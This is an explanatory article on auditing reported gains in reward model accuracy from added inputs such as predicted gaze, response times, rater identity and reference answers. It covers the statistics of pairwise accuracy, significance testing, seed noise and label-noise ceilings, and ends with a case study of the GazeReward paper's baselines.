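# Auditing large reported gains in reward model accuracy from added input features

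## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and added features

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers people like. Researchers judge a reward model mainly by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two responses the way a person did. Some papers report large gains in accuracy when the reward model receives an input besides the prompt and response, such as a recording of the reader's eye movements or a reference answer. Auditing such a report means finding out what caused the gain.

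### How a reward model learns from preferences

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training method in its title (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The last step uses the reward model in place of a human judge because nobody knows how to write a formula for what people want from an answer. People can still compare answers, and Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

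The data is therefore a set of preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are relative, so both responses in a pair may be correct, or both wrong. Some annotators use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale that forces a choice, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred, not how strongly. Some pairs don't come from a direct comparison. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, each response was rated separately, and a pair consists of the top-rated response and a random lower-rated one. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

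To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

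The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The reward model is usually an existing language model with one small layer on top that converts its last internal state into a number.

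The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Some extra inputs, such as the annotator's identity, are the same for both responses in a pair. If the reward model just adds a bonus for a certain annotator, the bonus cancels. Such an input can help only by changing how the reward model weighs the content of the responses.

### Pairwise accuracy and reward benchmarks

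Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a chosen response that leads by 0.01 counts as much as one that leads by 5.

Tied scores need a rule. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give half credit for them. For a set $S$ of preference pairs, their definition is

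$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{1}[r(x,y_c) = r(x,y_r)] \Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, count a win only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so a tie is as bad as an error. The choice can manufacture a small gain. Take 1,000 pairs of which a reward model gets 560 right, 400 wrong and 40 tied. Its accuracy is 58% with half credit and 56% without. Now add an input that is pure noise but breaks every tie. About 20 of the 40 tied pairs will come out right, and accuracy under the strict rule goes up by two percentage points, while under the half-credit rule it stays where it was. Exact ties are rare when scores are long decimals and common when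 a judge hands out whole numbers from 1 to 10.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) discards ties among the human votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for each LLM in its analysis of votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two LLMs. Discarding ties probably makes a test set easier, since it removes pairs that people could not rank, and accuracies from the two treatments are not comparable.

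A reward benchmark is a fixed, public set of preference pairs for measuring reward models. Lambert and colleagues built the first, RewardBench, because existing test sets came from ordinary annotation, where people disagree so often that accuracy tops out between 60% and 70%. They chose pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as working code against the same code with a bug, and sorted them into sections for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The best open model on their 2024 leaderboard scored 96.9% on chat and 76.8% on hard chat. An accuracy figure, or a gain in accuracy, therefore means little without the name of the test set. Lambert lists several successors, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

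### Four kinds of added feature

An added feature is any input to the reward model beyond the text of the prompt and the response. It is most useful to sort added features by where their information comes from, because the source determines how much they could help.

**Features derived from the same text.** A derived feature is one that a program computes from the prompt and response alone. Length is the simplest, and it predicts human votes. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks LLMs by such votes, finds that people prefer longer and more formatted answers. Predicted gaze is more elaborate, because a separate model has to estimate from the text where a reader's eyes would rest. One published claim of a large gain is based on predicted gaze.

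By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, describes this as the impossibility of creating information out of thin air. If $T$ is the text, $L$ the label and $F = g(T)$ a feature derived from the text, then $I(L; T, F) = I(L; T)$, so the text and feature together hold exactly as much information about the label as the text alone.

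The ceiling applies to an ideal predictor, however, and real reward models are far from ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) redefines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and under this definition computation can create information. For example, sorting a list of numbers adds no facts but makes the median easier to find. Similarly, a derived feature can help a small reward model by doing computation that the model would do badly itself. A gaze predictor may also supply patterns learned from human readers' eye movements. Both benefits should shrink as the text-only reward model gets stronger, so a large gain from a derived feature should raise suspicion about the comparison.

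A recorded feature is a measurement of a person or process. When that person is the annotator, the feature can show how they reacted to a particular response, which no analysis of the text would recover. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding mouse movements and webcam gaze raised reward model accuracy from 55% to 64%. The model needs a new recording for every response it scores.

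Response time, the time an annotator takes to decide, is cheaper to collect. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence accumulating until it crosses a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. They prove that, for linear reward functions, the error of learning from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times only during training, as a measure of preference strength, so the finished reward model scores plain text. With simulated annotators, their method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with only 61% to 83% of the data. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers. They suspect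 that the recorded times included time spent filling in ratings and justifications. When they replaced response time with the level of agreement among the four annotators of each pair, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 3.0 points higher than with the standard method, which indicates that the problem was the recorded times rather than the training procedure.

**Facts about people or sources.** The label on a preference pair depends on who gave it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A reward model without the rater's identity as an input can be right at most 51% of the time. If each person's taste is stable, a model with that input could be right every time. Let $p_H$ be the probability that person $H$ prefers the first response.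 The best achievable accuracy without the person's identity is $\max(\mathbb{E}[p_H],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[p_H])$, and with it is $\mathbb{E}[\max(p_H,\, 1-p_H)]$, which is never smaller.

Barreto and colleagues avoid the cancelling bonus by making the score a weighted sum of shared response features, with a separate set of weights for each person. In their tests on simulated raters, the reward model needed ten labelled examples from a new user to predict that user's preferences about 70% of the time. The benefit depends on disagreement between raters, which they built into the simulation. Where everyone agrees, knowing who the rater is cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, and the larger model may need more data to reach it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests a milder version of the feature, a summary of the user's history, by running reward models with and without it. Many datasets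 do not allow even this comparison; the Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, for example, came without voter identities.

The other fact of this kind is which model wrote each response. On the rating scale of *RSI Arena*, a gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes when the two answers do not differ in style. A predictor given only the two models' names would therefore get 64% of such pairs right. Model identity helps predict the label, but it cannot help choose between two answers from the same model, which is the choice a reward model faces in RLHF. It does not always help on a test set either. Chang and colleagues tried model identity and the identities of their most active users as inputs and dropped both.

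**Extra text.** The last kind is text that accompanies the response, which can be a reference answer, a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a critique. If a person or a stronger model writes it, it may supply facts that the reward model lacks, but text that the reward model writes for itself is effectively a derived feature.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference answers with 11 LLM judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two responses. With references from GPT-4o, a stronger model, the judges averaged 79.1% accuracy over five datasets. That is 6.8 points higher than with an earlier prompt that had no reference (72.3%) and 5.4 points higher than with the researchers' own prompt without one (73.7%). In another comparison, which held the prompt fixed, the judges averaged 73.3% with references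 they wrote themselves and 74.0% with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's knowledge added only 0.7 points. Much of the remaining improvement seems to have come from telling the judges more precisely how to use the reference.

Results for rubrics are mixed too. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like LLM responses sound in 47 languages, human-written rubrics raised preference accuracy by about 2.5 points when judges scored responses one at a time, and by about 1 point when they saw two responses together. In *C2* (2026), rubrics that a reward model wrote for itself lowered its accuracy. After the additional training the paper proposes, an eight-billion-parameter model reached 78.5% accuracy, matching the result achieved with rubrics from a model four times larger.

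How much critiques help a reward model can depend on the model it starts from. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) appended an LLM's critique to every response. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section rose from 55% to 75% for a reward model built on the small LLaMA2-7B, but fell from 90% to 87% for one built on Command R, which had already been through further training. Without critiques, the LLaMA2-7B version also scored 20% on the chat section, far below chance, so it systematically favoured the rejected response. Gains over such a baseline are hard to interpret.

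### Rival explanations of a large gain

An auditor has to distinguish between six possible explanations for a large reported gain. The published figures are often enough to test the first. The last is credible only after the auditor has ruled out the other five.

1. Chance: on a small test set, or after many attempts, luck alone can open a gap between two accuracies.
2. A weak baseline: the text-only baseline, which should be the same reward model trained and tuned in the same way without the added feature, may fall so far short of what the text allows that almost any addition would help.
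3. Leakage through the feature: the added feature may carry information about the test labels by a route that would not exist in real use, as would happen if someone applied to test pairs the method of *OpenRubrics* (2025), which writes rubrics from labelled training pairs and keeps those that reproduce the human label.
4. Contamination: test prompts or responses, or close copies of them, may be in the training data of the reward model or of whatever model produces the feature.
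5. A length or format shortcut: the feature may track an artifact, a property that predicts labels without reflecting quality, of the kind that Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, discovered in preference datasets and that reward models often exploit, according to Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*.
6. A real contribution: the feature supplies information about people's preferences that a well-built text-only baseline does not extract, and that will still be available when the reward model is in use.

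## Restating the gain: percentage points, chance level and noise

To test whether chance explains a reported gain, an auditor needs the accuracy with the added feature, the accuracy without it and the number of preference pairs in the test set. Abstracts often give something vaguer, such as "improves accuracy by 10%". This could mean a relative gain (from 50% to 55%, or from 70% to 77%), a gain of 10 percentage points (from 50% to 60%) or 10% fewer errors (from 80% to 82%). An auditor can resolve the ambiguity by finding both accuracies and subtracting to get the gain in percentage points.

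It also helps to compare each accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. The reported gain from adding mouse and gaze recordings, from 55% to 64%, is nine percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. It moves the reward model from 5 points above chance to 14. By contrast, a nine-point rise from 80% to 89% would remove almost half of the remaining errors. A text-only baseline close to 50% has learned very little from the text, so a weak baseline is the first explanation to check for the gain.

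Chance accuracy depends on how many responses the reward model chooses between. It is 50% for ordinary pairs but 25% in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which puts one chosen response against three rejected ones. An accuracy of 40% is well above chance there, but on pairs it would mean that the reward model tends to favour the rejected response.

### Sampling error in one accuracy

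Another test set of the same size and kind would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, because researchers want to measure a model's skill and have no special interest in those particular questions. For a reward model that ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the binomial standard error is

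$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pairs. The two are within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time. The last column below gives the accuracy gap that two reward models near 70% would need for significance at the usual 5% level if each had its own test set of that size.

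| Pairs | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 70% | SE at 90% | 95% margin at 70% | Gap needed, separate test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 2.7 points | 2.4 | 1.6 | ±4.8 | 6.8 |
| 700 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | ±3.4 | 4.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | ±1.6 | 2.3 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. If ties earn half credit, the binomial formula overstates the standard error. The right formula is then Miller's more general one, the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

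The relevant $n$ is the number of pairs used to compute the specific figure. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in total but only 160 in its section on following precise instructions. One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored 44.4% on that section, with a standard error of almost four points. A gain that appears only in such a small section needs much stronger evidence than a reader would expect from the size of the whole benchmark.

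### Two reward models on the same pairs

Researchers normally test both reward models on the same pairs, so treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets wastes information. Both models tend to get easy pairs right and mislabelled pairs wrong, so these pairs add noise to each accuracy but little to the difference between them.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, ignores every pair on which the two models are both right or both wrong. Call a pair a win if only the model with the added feature ranks it correctly, and a loss if only the baseline does. With $w$ wins and $l$ losses on $n$ pairs, the gain is $(w-l)/n$. If the feature made no difference, each of the $w+l$ pairs would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, like a coin toss. The difference $w-l$ would then average zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w+l}$, which gives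 the test statistic

$$z = \frac{w-l}{\sqrt{w+l}}.$$

Consider 400 pairs on which accuracy rises from 66% to 71%, or from 264 correct to 284. Wins must exceed losses by 20. With 40 wins and 20 losses, $z$ is about 2.6, and luck would produce a gap this large in either direction about once in 100 tries. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. With 80 wins and 60 losses, $z$ is only about 1.7, luck would do as much about 9 times in 100, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 10.8 points. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so a paper that prints only accuracies leaves out the number that decides the matter. (When wins and losses together number fewer than about 25, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer than $z$.)

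A reader without the counts can still estimate $z$ roughly. Treating the accuracies as if they came from separate test sets gives $z \approx 1.5$, which is usually too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is close to the binomial standard error of one model. By that rule, the standard error here is 2.4 points and $z$ is about 2.1. The models in that study generate answers, which adds randomness that a reward model with a fixed numerical score does not have. Two reward models built from the same starting model may therefore disagree less than the rule implies.

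The amount of disagreement also determines how large a test set should be. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points requires about 460 pairs if the two models rank 15% of pairs differently, and about 1,090 if they rank 35% differently. With smaller test sets, researchers miss more real gains and overestimate the ones they detect. On 350 pairs with 15% disagreement, a measured gain must exceed about four points to be significant, so a true gain of two points reaches significance only if noise at least doubles it. If researchers mostly publish significant results, large gains reported on small test sets will often be overestimates of small true gains.

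### Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator

All these formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs in preference datasets often aren't, because one prompt can supply several pairs and one annotator can label hundreds. If the added feature happens to help predict one of an annotator's labels, it will probably help predict many of that annotator's other labels, so counting each label as independent evidence overstates how certain the gain is.

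Clustered standard errors correct for this. Let $d_i$ be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, with mean $\bar d$, which is the gain. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where each $c$ is a cluster, such as all the pairs from one annotator. Deviations in the same direction within a cluster add up before the squaring, so they count for more. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, clustering raised the standard error of an accuracy by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, and just 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

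When clusters have equal size $m$ and results in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times what it would be if all results were independent. If 35 annotators each labelled 20 pairs, a correlation of just 0.1 multiplies the standard error by 1.7, so the 700 pairs give about the same precision as 240 independent ones.

The auditor has to choose how to group the data into clusters. With a recorded feature, annotators are the natural clusters, since people differ in how they use a mouse and in how well their webcam tracks their eyes, and a deployed reward model would be used with new people. With a derived feature, prompts may matter more. The software library *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates a common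 variance for all clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a single variance is only an approximation when some clusters are much more uniform than others. No method works well with a handful of clusters, and labelling more pairs with the same annotators doesn't increase the number of annotator clusters.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

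### Noise from training

McNemar's test compares two particular trained models, but papers usually claim more broadly that training with the added feature produces better reward models than training without it. Two runs of the same recipe still differ, because a random seed sets the initial values of new parameters and the order of the training data. If each condition has only one run, one model may score higher because of its seed, and no number of test pairs would reveal this.

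The two sources of noise add roughly as follows. Let $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ be the standard error due to the choice of test pairs, $s$ the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, and $k$ the number of runs in each arm:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gain}} \approx \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}.$$

With 700 pairs and 15% disagreement, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is about 1.5 points. If $s$ is 0.7 points and each arm has one run, the total is 1.8 points. Five runs per arm reduce the total to 1.5 points, and adding more runs leaves it at about 1.5. With one run per arm, a test set a hundred times larger reduces the total to 1.0 points, and enlarging the test set further leaves it at about 1.0.

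Papers that report "mean ± standard deviation over three seeds" therefore measure only one of the two sources of noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three runs of one model. It warns readers not to use them to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same test items.

The separation is less clean in practice than in the formula, because a small test set causes some of the spread between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second (the correlation was 3.1%). In its own experiments on how reliably image classifiers resist small changes to their input, the correlations were 96.3% and 45.5%, so some seeds there really were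 better.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) has the best measurement of how much reward model accuracy varies between seeds. The study trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five seeds for the later training on preferences. On human preferences about summaries and chatbot replies, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.3 and 0.8 points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of at most about 1.1 points, so seeds alone would almost never produce a five-point gain. However, the models for chatbot replies learned from roughly 22,000 pairs, and training on a few hundred or a few thousand is probably less stable.

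Reward models with nearly equal accuracy also disagreed often. When two of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, pretrained with different seeds, each picked the best of 16 responses, the models chose different ones more than half the time. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, found disagreement even among ten reward models that shared everything except the final layer that produces the score. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the score for the chosen response had a median between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the section of RewardBench. Much of that variance was a constant offset, which cancels when two responses are compared. The variance of the difference between the chosen and rejected scores averaged 2.37 on the chat section and 0.09 on reasoning. Models from fully separate training runs would probably differ more.

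Some recent measurements on language models show much more variation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured from single runs. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7 points. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm. The 68.7% run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A reward model that outputs a number cannot fail that way, so the result is more useful as a warning about single runs than as an estimate of seed variation in reward models.

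Agreement between two runs is weak evidence that noise is small. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two seeds of one preference-training method both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on one group of questions. Two seeds of another method scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall.

When an LLM judge writes out its reasoning, its answers vary between runs even without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on tests of 30 and 40 questions. Several published improvements over one 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within the range of that model's repeated scores. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise too.

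### Choosing the best of several variants

Researchers rarely try an added feature in only one form. They may feed gaze data in at different layers or summarise it in different ways, then report the version that did best. If they try six variants and none helps, each measured gain is noise around zero, but the largest of the six averages 1.27 standard errors above zero, assuming the gains are independent and normally distributed. On 350 pairs with 15% disagreement, that is an apparent gain of 2.6 percentage points. The largest gain averages 0.56 standard errors for two variants and 1.87 for twenty.

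Variants that share a baseline and a test set have correlated gains. If the correlation is 0.5, the best of six gains averages 0.9 standard errors, or 1.9 points in the same example. Choosing the best of several seeds has the same effect. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* mentions a 2021 experiment by Picard with 50 seeds of an image classifier, where the standard deviation was only 0.1 points but the best and worst seeds were 0.5 points apart.

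Reporting the best run is common and can be reasonable. Malik and colleagues list the best reward model across seeds and training settings for each combination of starting model and training data. Comparing best runs is fair when every combination gets a similar search, but the comparison favors the added feature if the version with it gets six runs and the text-only baseline gets one.

Ideally, researchers choose the variant on separate validation pairs and run it only once on the test set. If they did not, the auditor can correct for the number of attempts. *evalci* applies Holm's procedure to every comparison that the researchers ran. For the best of six variants, the procedure multiplies the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce so large a gap, by six. The result with 40 wins and 20 losses has a p-value of 0.0098, which becomes 0.059, just short of significance. The correction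 requires an accurate count of the attempts, which papers often do not give.

### The ceiling set by label noise

A gain can also be too large to believe, because disagreement between annotators caps the accuracy of any text-only model. *TripScore* (2025), a method for scoring travel plans, calculates such a limit from the rate at which annotators agree, and for preference pairs the derivation is short. Assume that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability $r$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A$ is

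$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, $r$ is 77%. A perfect reward model would match one annotator's label 77% of the time, and no model that sees only the text should do much better.

An accuracy between 65% and 77% is not suspicious, although researchers often treat the agreement rate as the limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed with simulations that a model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate, especially when annotators are noisy. This happens because errors by either annotator can lower the agreement rate, but a perfect model loses accuracy only from the errors of the one annotator it is scored against.

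Real disagreement is not uniform, since some pairs are obvious and others are close to a coin toss. This can only lower the ceiling. Let $p_i$ be the share of annotators who would prefer the first response in pair $i$, and let $q_i = |2p_i - 1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The best possible accuracy comes from always predicting the majority's choice. This is the definition of the ceiling that Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses. Averaging over pairs,

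$$A = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[q]}{2}.$$

Because $q$ lies between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}[q]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$ and at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}$. With 65% agreement, the ceiling is therefore between 65% and 77%. It is 77% if every pair is equally hard, and 65% if annotators are unanimous on 30% of pairs and split evenly on the rest.

Published agreement rates for preference data are somewhat higher than in this example. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions, which put the accuracy ceilings at 86% and 84% at most. The largest reward model of Eisenstein and colleagues reached 79.5% on summaries of Reddit posts. This is between the 76% agreement rate and the 86% ceiling, as the theory allows, although the agreement rate may come from a different set of labels.

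The ceiling also applies to features derived from the text, because they contain only information already in it. If the ceiling is 77% and a text-only baseline scores 70%, a ten-point gain from predicted gaze would exceed the ceiling. Inoshita treats a result significantly above the ceiling as a sign of one of three problems: the ceiling estimate is too low, the test annotations have leaked, or the labels used to estimate the ceiling don't match those in the test.

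The estimated maximum accuracy can easily be too low. An agreement rate of 65% measured on 200 pairs has a 95% interval from 58% to 72%, so the corresponding maximum ranges from 70% to 83%. In Inoshita's data on emotions in text, with three or four annotators per item, changing only the statistical method moved the estimated lowest achievable error rate from 26% to 39%.

Annotator agreement is also often measured on different kinds of labels from those in the test set. If each test label is the majority vote of three annotators who are each right 77% of the time, the labels are right 87% of the time, and the accuracy ceiling rises to the same figure. Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagreed raises it further. Agreement among trained experts may be a poor guide to crowdworkers' labels. Disagreement between ordinary annotators hardly matters on benchmarks with checkable answers, such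 as most of RewardBench.

The argument fails altogether when the added feature comes from the annotator whose label the model predicts. The 77% describes how well the text can predict the choice of an annotator picked at random. A recording of one annotator's mouse movements can also reveal that person's passing preferences and mistakes, so accuracy could in principle approach 100%. Including the annotator's identity as a feature can also raise the limit. A result under 77% does not rule out leakage from a recorded feature, because a leaking feature can add many points to a weak baseline and still leave it below the limit.

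## Is the baseline strong enough? A claim built on predicted gaze

GazeReward gives a reward model predicted eye movements as an extra input. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy gains of over 10% from the method "across diverse human preference datasets". Its published tables are detailed, which makes it a good case for checking whether a weak baseline explains a gain.

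### How GazeReward works

GazeReward uses predicted gaze, not recordings of people reading its prompts and responses. A gaze predictor, which other researchers designed to imitate recordings of people reading, takes the prompt and response and estimates how long a reader would look at each word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two predictors. The smaller has 17.5 million parameters and outputs the total time a reader spends on each word. The larger has 125 million parameters and outputs five measures, including total reading time and the length of the first look. Both stay fixed while the reward model trains. They learned from small English reading datasets with 12 to 84 readers each.

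A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. GazeReward's projector, a small network with 0.53 million parameters, converts the predicted reading measures for each token into an embedding of the same length. One version, GazeConcat, places the gaze embeddings before the text embeddings, which roughly doubles the length of the input. The other, GazeAdd, adds each gaze embedding to the embedding of the matching text token. The projector trains together with the reward model.

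Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Mistral 7B. They trained on about 6,600 pairs from OASST1, where volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations, and about 5,900 pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 annotators rated responses for helpfulness, and the higher-rated response in each pair counts as chosen. They trained each model with and without predicted gaze, using three random seeds, and also tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench.

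### The reported gains

The table shows the text-only accuracy and the highest accuracy that any version with gaze reached.

| Test set | Starting model | Text only | Best with gaze | Gain in points | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 (416 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 | 6.6% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 | 9.2% |
| | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 7.1% |
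| HelpSteer2 (364 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 | 13.9% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% | 9.1 | 17.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | 4.6 | 8.5% |
| RewardBench (2,985 pairs) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.4% | 11.5 | 24.4% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 58.5% | 7.6 | 14.8% |
| | Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 60.5% | 19.3 | 46.9% |

The "over 10%" gain is relative, and no result on OASST1 reaches it. The OASST1 gains are still the most believable, because the three baselines there are well above chance and within a point of each other. Each gain is about two to two and a half standard errors, assuming the usual standard error for 416 pairs.

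On HelpSteer2 the baselines have learned almost nothing. Guessing would get about 182 of the 364 pairs right, the Llama 3 8B baseline gets about 194 (53.3%), and the best version with gaze gets about 227 (62.4%). The standard error of a single run is 2.6 points, so the baseline's score is compatible with guessing. The 62.4% is the best of six versions, which average 59.6%. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, since every version with gaze beat its baseline on every test set. Something about adding the gaze input does seem to help these reward models, but these results are not enough to tell whether the predicted reading times are responsible.

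The RewardBench baselines are even stranger. If every pair counts equally, the standard error is 0.9 points, which puts the Mistral baseline of 41.2% nearly ten standard errors below guessing. This reward model may consistently favour the wrong response. Reversing its scores would then give 58.8%, only 1.7 points below the best version with gaze, although a researcher couldn't use the reversed model as a fair baseline because deciding to reverse it requires the test labels. Alternatively, some scores may be tied, and GazeReward's accuracy rule counts ties as errors. If 17.6% of pairs were tied and the model guessed on the others, it would also score 41.2%. An auditor with the scores could tell which explanation is right by counting ties. In either case, the relative gain of 46.9% means very little, since replacing the baseline with random guessing would give a relative gain of 21%.

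The size of the RewardBench gains depends mostly on the baselines. The nine GazeConcat results all fall between 57.8% and 60.5%, regardless of the starting model and gaze measures, while the three baselines range from 41.2% to 50.9%. Mistral has by far the largest gain because its baseline is by far the lowest.

A baseline can change a lot between versions of the same paper. The preprint of *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) gave a single figure for each setting, with no spread across seeds. For Llama 3 8B on OASST1, text-only accuracy was 58.6% and the best accuracy with gaze was 73.1%, a gain of 14.5 points. In the final version the gain is 6.0 points. Text-only accuracy rose by 6.9 points, which is more than the remaining gain, and the best accuracy with gaze fell by 1.6. The better baseline therefore accounts for about four fifths of the drop in the gain.

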